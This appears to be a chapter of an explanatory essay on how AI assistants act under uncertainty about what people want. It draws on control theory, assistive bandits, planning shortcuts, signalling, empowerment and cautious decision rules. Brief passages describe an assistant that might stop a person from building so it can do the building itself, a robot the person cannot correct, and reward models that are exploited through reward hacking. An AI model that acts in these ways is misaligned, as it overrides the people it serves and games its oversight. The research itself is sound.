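Control theorists have reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about certainty equivalence. They study systems of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$ with a quadratic cost, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, and $w$ is noise. The controller measures the state, but the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that if the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are off by a small amount $\epsilon$, treating them as true raises the average cost by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$. An error half as large does a quarter of the damage. They then add random noise with variance $s^2$ to the controller's actions so that it keeps learning. After $T$ steps, the squared estimation error is of order $1/(s^2T)$, so over $T$ steps the errors cost about $1/s^2$. The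 noise itself costs about $s^2T$. The total extra cost is therefore roughly

$$\frac{1}{s^2} + s^2T$$

which is smallest at $s^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Running the controller 100 times as long makes the total extra cost only about 10 times as large.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that a cleverer way of exploring couldn't do much better than certainty equivalence with added noise. For any typical system, every algorithm has an extra cost of order at least $\sqrt{T}$ on some system close to it. Certainty equivalence with added noise matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, including how the limit depends on the number of state variables and actions.

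The proof starts from the seller's problem in another form. Suppose a one-variable controller always sets $u = -0.5x$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, the state halves at each step, apart from noise. If $A = 1.25$ and $B = 1.5$, it also halves, because $1.25 - 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The controller can't tell these systems apart, however long it runs, unless it departs from its rule. Any algorithm with a low extra cost has to tell such systems apart, so it has to make some departures, which add to its cost.

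The control results therefore don't contradict those of Kaji and colleagues. The successful controller adds noise on purpose, while their decision maker follows its rule exactly. The two groups also judge success differently. A total extra loss of order $\sqrt{T}$ disappears from the long-run average, but it still matters to a planner that discounts the future. Khezeli and Bitar judged a pricing policy by its undiscounted loss and found that random deviations gave almost the same $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

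Some features of the control problem make exploration easier. Random disturbances keep moving the state, which gives the controller much of the information it needs, so it has to add its own noise only to learn the rest. Small errors do little harm, and small random actions anywhere in a linear system give evidence about the whole system. Many other problems lack these features. If a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct choices, for example, random deviations will hardly ever find it. Simchowitz and Foster note that this kind of exploration can take exponentially long in general problems with discrete states and actions.

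There are two further reasons to be careful about applying these results to an assistant. First, the guarantees hold only when the estimates are fairly accurate, and Mania and colleagues find that a controller designed to tolerate model errors is safer when uncertainty is moderate. Second, these controllers are given the cost function and learn how the world responds to them, whereas an assistant's main difficulty is that it doesn't know the cost function.

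### From prices to people

Some of the pricing theory applies directly to an assistant. Suppose an assistant chooses the number of suggestions, $x$, to make each day, and the person's rating of the day is $\alpha + \beta x$ plus normal noise. If interruptions do a known harm of $x^2/2$, this is mathematically the same as the advertising problem, and the theorems Kaji and colleagues proved hold. The assistant will settle on a wrong estimate of how much its suggestions help.

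Most preferences don't fit this model. People reveal them more often through choices than through ratings, the options seldom lie along a line, and a dissatisfied person can complain. For these preferences, reasoning from prices to values is an analogy. It shows one way learning could stop, but the probabilities in the theorems don't apply.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) proves results directly about preferences when the person is also still learning what they like. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to use, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions, not the rewards. Someone trying out ways to arrange a desk with a robot's help is in roughly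 this position.

If the person already knows what they like and only makes random mistakes, the robot can simply use whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Its total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long they continue.

The same robot can fail if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose someone knows what a town holiday is like, tries the mountains once in terrible weather, and from then on suggests whichever trip has been better so far. The robot sees that they mostly suggest the town and keeps booking it, so they never find out that the mountains are usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one familiar option and one unfamiliar option, the person and robot settle permanently on the worse option with positive probability. The robot fails because it mistakes the person's early guess for a settled preference.

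The robot can fix this by trying every arm on a schedule that becomes sparser over time but never ends, and otherwise using the arm that the person suggests most often. If the person suggests the arm with the best record to date more often than any other arm, the average loss per round goes to zero. In simulations where the robot had to choose between acting and letting the person act, it learned similar policies. It first tried different arms so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally used the arm that seemed best.

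To see how much the robot's assumption matters, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner. There were four arms and 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. This is how much the robot's help changed the total reward:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of the person | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
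| Stays after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising or uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew what they liked, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The loss in the last row under the right model comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched that person by following every suggestion.

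The person who was easiest to help stays with an arm after a reward and switches after a failure. On their own, they keep going back to bad arms and never settle on the best one. But the robot can infer exactly what happened in the last round from each of their suggestions. With its help, this person's total loss was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. People whose suggestions were more random were harder to help, because the robot could infer less about what they had experienced.

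A robot generally did better with the wrong model of how someone learns than when it assumed they weren't learning at all. There were exceptions, and the person in the first row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model. Chan and colleagues used simple strategies in place of real people, so how well such a robot would work depends on how people actually discover what they like.

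## Can an assistant plan for its own learning in practice?

An assistant can use full Bayesian planning to decide when to ask, when to wait and when to try the mountains. With two trips and one question, this planning is simple enough to do by hand. A realistic task has far more goals and actions, and the person may behave differently once they know the assistant is watching.

### Treating the person as part of the environment

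An assistance game has two players, but if the assistant has a fixed model of how the person acts, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone. The person is then part of the environment and responds to each situation with known probabilities, so only the reward function is hidden. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Rohin Shah and co-authors showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for such a person means solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the state is hidden.

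Let $V(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward the assistant can get from state $s$ with belief $b$. Then

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\bar r_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, V(s_y, b_y)\Big]$$

Here $\bar r_b$ is the mean reward under belief $b$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $y$ is whatever the assistant sees next, including the person's next action. The state and belief then become $s_y$ and $b_y$. Because $b_y$ appears inside the equation, an action can be worth taking for the information it reveals.

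Like exact dual control, the equation is hard to solve because there are too many possible beliefs. If the person can react in ten ways each turn, there are a hundred possible histories after two turns and ten billion after ten, and each may lead to a different belief. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that POMDPs are computationally intractable in general. Practical planners therefore need shortcuts.

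### A shortcut that expects free answers

One old shortcut, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. For each candidate reward function $r_i$, the assistant works out $Q^*_i(s,a)$, the reward it would get by taking action $a$ now and acting with full knowledge of $r_i$ from then on. It then picks the action with the highest average:

$$\sum_i p_i\, Q^*_i(s,a)$$

This takes one ordinary planning problem per candidate, with no beliefs to keep track of. But it gives no credit for information. Suppose an action leads to state $s'$ and reveals $y$, and let $V^*_i(s')$ be the most the assistant could get from there if it knew that $r_i$ was true. Averaged over what the assistant might see, the future is worth

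$$\sum_y P(y) \sum_i b_y(i)\, V^*_i(s') = \sum_i p_i V^*_i(s')$$

because the possible later beliefs average out to the present one. What the action reveals has dropped out of the sum. A question that costs anything therefore always looks worse than doing nothing, if doing nothing leaves the same options open.

Suppose the holiday assistant has until Friday to book, is 50% sure of A, and would have to wait a day for an answer. On Monday it compares three plans:

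| Planning method | What it assumes about learning | Monday's choice | Reward it predicts | Reward it can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the average | It will learn nothing more | Book the town | 3 | 3 |
| QMDP | It will know everything tomorrow | Do nothing | 10 | 3 |
| Full Bayesian planning | It will learn only if it asks | Ask | 9 | 9 |

QMDP values asking at 9 and doing nothing at 10, so the assistant does nothing. On Tuesday it makes the same calculation. On Friday it can't wait another day, so it books the town without asking.

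Unlike acting on the average, QMDP at least assigns value to keeping options open. It is exactly right if the answer will arrive after the next step whatever the assistant does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies the more general case in which the answer arrives by itself after some time, like the waiting taxi driver's next passenger.

### Learning first, or learning while helping

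Another way to keep planning simple is to split it in two. The assistant first collects demonstrations or answers and fits a reward function, then optimises that function. Shah and co-authors argued against this split and, according to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, showed that an assistant that learns and acts in the same process can satisfy people's preferences better.

Suppose the holidaymaker also has a preference between mountain huts and hotels, which matters only if they go to the mountains. An assistant that learns before it helps has to ask both questions, which subtracts 2. One that learns while it helps asks about huts only if the first answer is "mountains", so if it gives that answer a 50% chance, its questions subtract 1.5 on average. While it waits for the first answer, it can book the dog into kennels, which the person needs for either trip.

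Some evidence suggests that such behaviour can emerge without anyone programming it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman object that people usually have to supply rewards or demonstrations before training, when they know least about what would help. They trained neural networks on an assistance game instead. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), the networks learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that games like this one had at most about ten possible reward functions.

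### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues designed a Minecraft game with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant can both move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Correct placements and removals earn a point, and incorrect ones lose a point. Digging out the foundation requires hardly any knowledge of the goal, but placing the final decorations requires a lot.

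They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. It had to use the same noisy reward to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions, and part of that reward came from the person's actions. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess using a neural network and a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do next and how much each action is worth. AssistanceZero trains its network to make both predictions, as well as to suggest promising actions and estimate future reward, as AlphaZero's network already does.

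The network can't list $10^{400}$ probabilities, so it predicts the block type at each position separately, which takes only 11,000 numbers. This loses the links between positions, such as two walls probably having the same height. But the reward counts blocks one at a time, so the separate predictions are enough to score a move. The network recovers the links when it makes a new prediction after seeing more of the person's behaviour.

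The search tries an action for the assistant and samples a reaction from the predicted human actions. It adds both to the history, predicts the goal again, and scores the step by its average reward over the predicted goals. After repeating this for many possible futures, it favours the actions that led to the most reward. Because the belief about the goal changes along each simulated future, the search can in principle value an action for what it reveals, which QMDP can't do.

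Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on unseen houses, with a simulated person trained to imitate people:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
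| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The best version of PPO received reward only for its own blocks, so it was no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could be dangerous because it might stop the person from building so that it can do the building itself.

They also ran a study with 16 people. Each person built one house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and a human expert who couldn't see the goal. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They especially liked how it handled corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others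 like them.

An assistant can learn a complicated goal while it works, at least in this game. An AssistanceZero model without memory gave no help, which suggests that the gains depend on what the assistant infers from the person's earlier actions.

The results give much less evidence about whether the assistant seeks information on purpose. It has no way to ask a question, and the person reveals the design by building. An assistant that acted on the average and updated its belief after every block might do nearly as well, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test one that used the same predictions. Their training also used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of an immediate one, in a task that can last 1,500 steps. Early experiments whose benefits come late would count for almost nothing. A language-model version, which they propose but haven't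 built, would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions.

### When no action can correct the robot

All of this relies on the assistant's model of the person. The usual model describes someone who works as if alone, without thinking about what the assistant learns from their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot with this model can reach a point where the person cannot correct it.

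In their block-building example, the person and the robot each have one block left to add. The first shape needs both at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. For a robot that expects near-perfect play, a block at the side doubles the odds of the first shape, so a belief of $b$ in that shape rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the maximum, however rational the robot assumes the person is. If $b$ is below one third, the maximum is below one half, so the robot adds its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the second shape and adds the side block. Someone who wants the first shape will get the second whatever they do, only because the robot started with more than two-thirds belief in the wrong goal.

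A limit like this appears whenever every ideal move for one goal is also ideal for another. It comes from how the robot interprets the evidence, so a better planning method wouldn't remove it.

### Reading actions as signals

The robot can do better if it assumes that the person chooses moves partly for what they communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have it imagine a person who is working with a literal-minded robot, one that reads actions as above and sometimes picks the worse reply. With a starting belief of 30% in the first shape, and a moderately noisy imagined robot, their formulas give these expected rewards for the person's two moves:

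| Person's move | If they want the first shape | If they want the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape should now put the block on top, because that removes all doubt for a literal-minded robot. A block at the side therefore suggests the first shape. If the real robot assumes that the person is fairly reliable ($\beta = 5$), seeing a block at the side raises its belief in the first shape from 30% to 93%. The literal reading could raise it to at most 46%. As $\beta$ grows, the real robot's belief approaches certainty.

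This works only if the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best reply, it would complete the second shape after either move, and someone who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer the top. When its mistakes are very rare, the preference for the top is so weak that only an almost perfectly rational person would act on it.

Real people may not be sending signals. Suppose someone who wants the second shape picks one of the two good moves at random. If both robots start with an accurate 30% belief that the person wants the first shape, the literal robot builds the right shape 70% of the time and the signal-reading robot 65%. If the person does signal, the literal robot is still right 70% of the time, but the signal-reading robot is always right. Reading signals is therefore better on average if more than one person in seven signals. If the starting belief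 is 10%, the literal robot is right 90% of the time with someone who doesn't signal and the signal-reading robot 55%, so more than about 78% of people would have to signal for reading signals to be better.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers worry about this sensitivity, but answer that a signal-reading robot gives people more control however accurate its model is. This seems right for someone who understands the convention, since they can get either shape from any starting belief. But someone who doesn't know the convention can end up worse off. The example also involved no real people.

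The method also justifies the one-step shortcut for some problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if the best signals for different goals never overlap and signaling doesn't hurt performance on the task itself. The robot can then infer the goal from one action, so the assumption behind QMDP holds and planning one step ahead is optimal for the whole game. Checking whether a game qualifies takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

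This class is fairly narrow. Each goal needs its own signal, so there must be at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game doesn't qualify, because it has a little over 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ goals. The office-supplies game doesn't qualify either, because the person who slightly prefers staples gives up some value by making one of each.

### Two controllers who know different things

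In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that this can fail when two parties act on different information, even if the dynamics are still linear, the cost function quadratic and the noise Gaussian.

Suppose a number starts at a random distance from zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The first controller sees it exactly and can shift it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second controller sees the result with noise of standard deviation 1 and can shift it without penalty. The final penalty is the square of the remaining distance from zero.

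If the first controller does nothing, the second removes most of the distance but makes errors because of the noise, and the expected cost is 0.96. If the first controller moves the number all the way to zero, the expected cost is 1. No linear rule has an expected cost below about 0.96. But if the first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the average squared shift is about 10.1, which adds 0.40 to the expected cost. The second controller can then tell 5 from −5 almost perfectly, despite the noise, and remove what is left, so the total stays at about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rule.

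The first controller often moves the number away from zero because this makes it easier for the second controller to read. In the standard problem, a single controller can allow for its own past actions, but here the second controller doesn't know what the first one did. Each controller's best rule depends on the other's, so neither rule can be designed alone. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but didn't find it, and researchers are still working on the problem. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026) extends it to more than two stages.

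A person's actions both do some of the work and tell the assistant what the person wants, so the person's rule for acting and the assistant's have to be worked out together. Using a fixed model of the person avoids this difficulty by setting the person's rule in advance, but the model goes out of date once people adapt to the assistant.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what a person and an assistant can learn together over many rounds, when the person's preference may change between rounds. With ten preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of rules to choose from. Their efficient algorithms earn, in the long run, at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

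That is a worst case, and many games will go better. A bigger obstacle is that the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. The person's algorithm rarely changes its signals, so that the assistant's algorithm has time to adapt.

### Robots that probe people

A robot can also experiment on people to improve its model of them, as Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues explored in 2016. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) simulates a robot and a person moving around the same space. The person heads for a goal and moves away from the robot when it comes close. One version of the robot goes where its uncertainty is greatest, another avoids uncertainty, and a third heads for its own goal and learns from whatever it happens to observe. A safety controller overrides any of them when it gets too close to the person.

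The table gives the average number of times the safety controller stepped in over 100 time steps:

| What the robot has to learn | Seeks uncertainty | Ignores uncertainty | Avoids uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves on their own | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

Exploring made no difference when the robot only had to learn how the person moves on their own, because the robot's actions don't affect that evidence. When it had to learn how the person reacts, the exploring robot learned the best model. The robot that avoided uncertainty ran away from the person. Its predictions were accurate while it kept its distance but poor in new situations, much like the seller whose forecasts are right only at €4.

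The safety controller made the exploring robot's model somewhat worse by keeping it away from the most informative positions. This effect disappeared when the simulated person reacted to the robot from further away, since the robot could then learn from a safe distance.

Exploration burdens the person, because the robot repeatedly comes close to see what they do. Pandya and Liu measured how accurate the models were and how often safety overrides occurred, but not whether the person was better off. No real people took part.

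### Helping without working out the goal

Some researchers avoid the problem by building assistants that don't infer a reward function. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, their ability to affect what happens next. They proposed this partly because inferring goals goes wrong if the assistant considers the wrong set of possible goals or misunderstands how the person behaves.

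*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures a person's empowerment as the mutual information between their current action and later states, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict those states. Suppose someone is equally likely to walk through any of four doors. The measure is two bits if each door leads to a different room, and zero if they all lead to the same room, because the choice then has no effect. An assistant that clears obstacles raises the measure without knowing where the person wants to go.

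The earlier method estimates empowerment by simulating random behaviour and seeing how widely the outcomes vary. The newer one trains a network to judge which future states are likely with and without knowledge of the person's action, and rewards the assistant for the difference. The researchers tested both in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. These are the average rewards:

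| Kitchen | Newer empowerment method | Inferring a reward function | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method that infers a reward function did worse than acting at random in the cramped room. But it recovers only a single reward function, so the test compares empowerment with a plug-in estimate, not with an assistant that keeps a belief over reward functions and plans to learn more.

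There is also a theorem connecting empowerment to reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability $\beta$, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\text{empowerment}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e} \times \text{average reward}$$

so high empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward. But the average covers all possible reward functions, drawn evenly. The guarantee therefore rests on a belief after all, a very open one that never changes. An assistant that has watched someone search for walking boots would be ignoring useful evidence.

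Empowerment can also conflict with what people want, because many good choices rule out other options. In the paper's example, a family decides to have a child and then has fewer options for travel. The holiday assistant would have this problem much sooner, because buying a non-refundable ticket to the mountains reduces what the person can still do, even if the mountains are where they want to go.

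## When should the assistant guard against bad cases instead of maximising the average?

Sometimes an assistant can't ask, wait or experiment, so it has to book based on what it already believes. At 90% belief in A, acting on the average means booking the mountains, which has an expected reward of 7 but a one-in-ten chance of a holiday worth −20. The town is worth 3 for certain. Many careful people would choose the town, and it is also the best option under several well-known decision rules.

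### Four careful rules

A *worst-case rule* scores each option $x$ by its lowest reward under any candidate, $\min_i r_i(x)$, and picks the option with the highest score. It uses probabilities only to decide which candidates are possible.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available under the same candidate. The regret of $x$ under $r_i$ is $\max_y r_i(y) - r_i(x)$, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The mountains have a regret of 30 if B is true, while the town has a regret of 7 either way.

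A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, giving $\bar r(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[r(x)]$. At 90% belief, the variance for the mountains is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 30^2 = 81$. Their score is $7 - 81\lambda$, which falls below the town's 3 when $\lambda$ is above about 0.05.

*CVaR* averages the results within the worst fraction $f$ of cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* uses a form that also works when the cut-off falls in the middle of an outcome:

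$$\text{CVaR} = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \sigma - r)\big]\right)$$

For the mountains with $f = 0.2$, the best $\sigma$ is 10 and the result is $10 - 3/0.2 = -5$. This is the average over the worst 20% of cases, half of which are worth −20 and half 10. A simpler measure, *value at risk*, is the reward at the edge of the worst 20%, which is 10 here and would still be 10 if the wrong trip were worth −2,000.

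| Rule, at 90% belief in A | Mountains | Sea | Town | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 7 | −17 | 3 | Mountains |
| Worst-case reward | −20 | −20 | 3 | Town |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 30 | 30 | 7 | Town |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | −1.1 | −25.1 | 3 | Town |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −5 | −20 | 3 | Town |

The worst-case and regret rules would still choose the town even with 99.99% belief in A. CVaR is more flexible and switches back to the mountains if it averages over at least the worst 43% of cases.

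If the person can answer a question after all, asking first is the best choice under every rule. It is worth 9 under both A and B, so it has the highest mean, the best worst case, no variance and a regret of only 1.

One objection to all four rules is that they count the same harm twice. The −20 is supposed to measure how bad the wrong trip would be, including how much the person would mind. If a one-in-ten chance of that trip ought to put them off, the number should be −60 or lower, and the average would then favour the town without an extra penalty for risk. The best reply is that the assistant may have good reason to distrust its numbers, including the 90%.

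### An adversary who has to pay

The economics paper *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) models this distrust precisely. Its decision maker has an approximate model and fears that the truth is some distortion of it. An imaginary adversary chooses the distortion, within limits set by relative entropy, also called KL divergence, which RLHF uses to limit drift.

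QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* works through a one-period version. An "evil alter ego" replaces the belief $p$ with another belief $q$ to make an option look as bad as possible, but pays a price $\theta$ for each unit of divergence. The option's score is

$$\min_q \left[\sum_i q_i r_i + \theta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives the adversary's choice:

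$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-r_i/\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\,e^{-r_j/\theta}$$

The adversary shifts probability towards the candidates under which the option does badly. Substituting this back makes $r_i + \theta\log(q_i/p_i)$ equal to $-\theta \log Z$ for every candidate, so the score is

$$-\theta \log \sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\theta}$$

This is the *entropic risk* of the option. QuantEcon credits control theorists with an earlier version of the formula, for risk-averse controllers that treat their probabilities as correct. Someone who distrusts the belief can therefore make the same choices as someone who trusts it but dislikes risk.

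For the mountains, the adversary multiplies the odds of B by $e^{30/\theta}$. The last column replaces the exact score with a variance penalty of $1/(2\theta)$:

| Price $\theta$ | Adversary's probability of B | Entropic score | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 6.56 | 6.60 |
| 20 | 33% | 4.03 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 69% | −0.68 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 98% | −8.60 | −1.10 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | −17.70 | −33.50 |

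The town scores 3 whatever the value of $\theta$, because it is worth the same under A and B. The assistant therefore switches to the town when $\theta$ drops below about 16.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* to connect three rules that developers had treated as separate heuristics. The score approaches the mean as the penalty for distorting the belief grows, and the worst case as the penalty shrinks to zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\theta$, but for other distributions this is only an approximation.

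The table shows how badly the approximation can fail. At $\theta = 1$ it scores the mountains at −33.5, although no candidate rates them below −20. At $\theta = 20$ it is too lenient because it doesn't account for the bad outcome being rare and extreme. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the first problem with ten reward models, eight of which give an answer a high score while two flag it. If $\theta$ is small enough, the penalty pushes the answer's overall score below the lowest of the ten scores.

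CVaR can also be described using an adversary, but a different one. For CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to five without penalty. This raises the probability of B from 10% to 50%, which gives the mountains a value of −5.

The mathematics doesn't prove that caution is right, because Hahami and colleagues also derive a mirror-image formula, $\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\theta}]$, in which uncertainty raises an option's score. It treats $e^{r/\theta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages those probabilities. An assistant that maximises expected reward needs neither formula. The argument for the cautious formula depends on how likely the belief is to be wrong and how much damage the error would do.

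It also leaves open what $\theta$ should be. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient that limits drift in RLHF, which removes one setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two have distinct roles. A developer can let a model move far from its starting point without knowing how wrong the reward model might be.

### Robots, lava and pots of gold

The first experiments with these rules used small worlds and simple beliefs. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes she chose a function that produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind.

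A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava. A reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour on her map, so the robot considers both plausible. It samples reward functions from its belief about the true one and plans for the worst case among them.

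The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. For the cautious robot, the sorting made it harder to infer which reward functions fitted the designer's choice and how uncertain to be about them. But the literal robot lacked both a belief over reward functions and a cautious rule, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the caution.

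The assistant can take the worst case over the whole route or at each step separately. Suppose a two-day trip spends one day in the mountains and one at the sea, with the usual rewards for each day. Its total is −10 under both A and B. Taking the worst case day by day gives −40, which no single reward function would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suggest this is because a small sample may not contain one reward function that gives every kind of terrain a low reward.

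*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* offers a compromise that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight on the mean. For the holiday with CVaR over the worst 20%, the mountains score $7\lambda - 5(1-\lambda)$, so the assistant books them only if $\lambda$ is above two thirds.

One test used factory machines that age in four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, while leaving them alone is usually cheap but occasionally very costly, and more so as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy optimised for mean reward never replaced anything. The policy optimised for CVaR over the worst 1% always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two before it. Mixtures of the two gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

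Randomising can help an assistant that follows a cautious rule, though one that maximises expected reward never needs to do it. Either the mountains or the sea alone could be worth −20, but tossing a coin between them would have an expected reward of −5 whether A or B was true. If the town were the motorway junction worth −10, the cautious assistant would do better to toss the coin than to choose the town.

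*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the compromise to robots that move continuously and don't know the physics of their environment in advance. One robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border after learning from just three comparisons between demonstrations. A robot arm, which learned from five comparisons, had to reach a target, sometimes with a region in the way that none of its demonstrations had entered.

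| What the robot maximised | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm's steps at target | Arm's steps in unfamiliar region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Mix of mean and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

Under the robot's own belief, no rule can achieve a higher expected reward than maximising the mean reward. These gains must therefore come from a mismatch between the belief and the truth, or from difficulties in training. In the first task, Javed and colleagues found that the mean reward was about as high for standing in the safe area as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to work. This problem came from the robot's belief, which was based on three comparisons.

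The arm's test also counts avoiding the unfamiliar region as a success. If the region had been valuable, the cautious arm would have missed out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own robot, which avoids unknown lava but would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

### When reward models share their mistakes

A language model's reward function has far too many parameters for the exact methods used in these small worlds. Developers often train an *ensemble* of several reward models instead and treat each one as a candidate reward function. They can then use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a variance penalty. The ensemble serves as a rough belief about the true reward function, but its spread is useful only if the models make different mistakes.

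Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when they make the same ones. If each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}$$

An ensemble of $J$ models with correlation $\rho$ is therefore as accurate as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models. At a correlation of one half, ten models are as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never make the ensemble more accurate than two.

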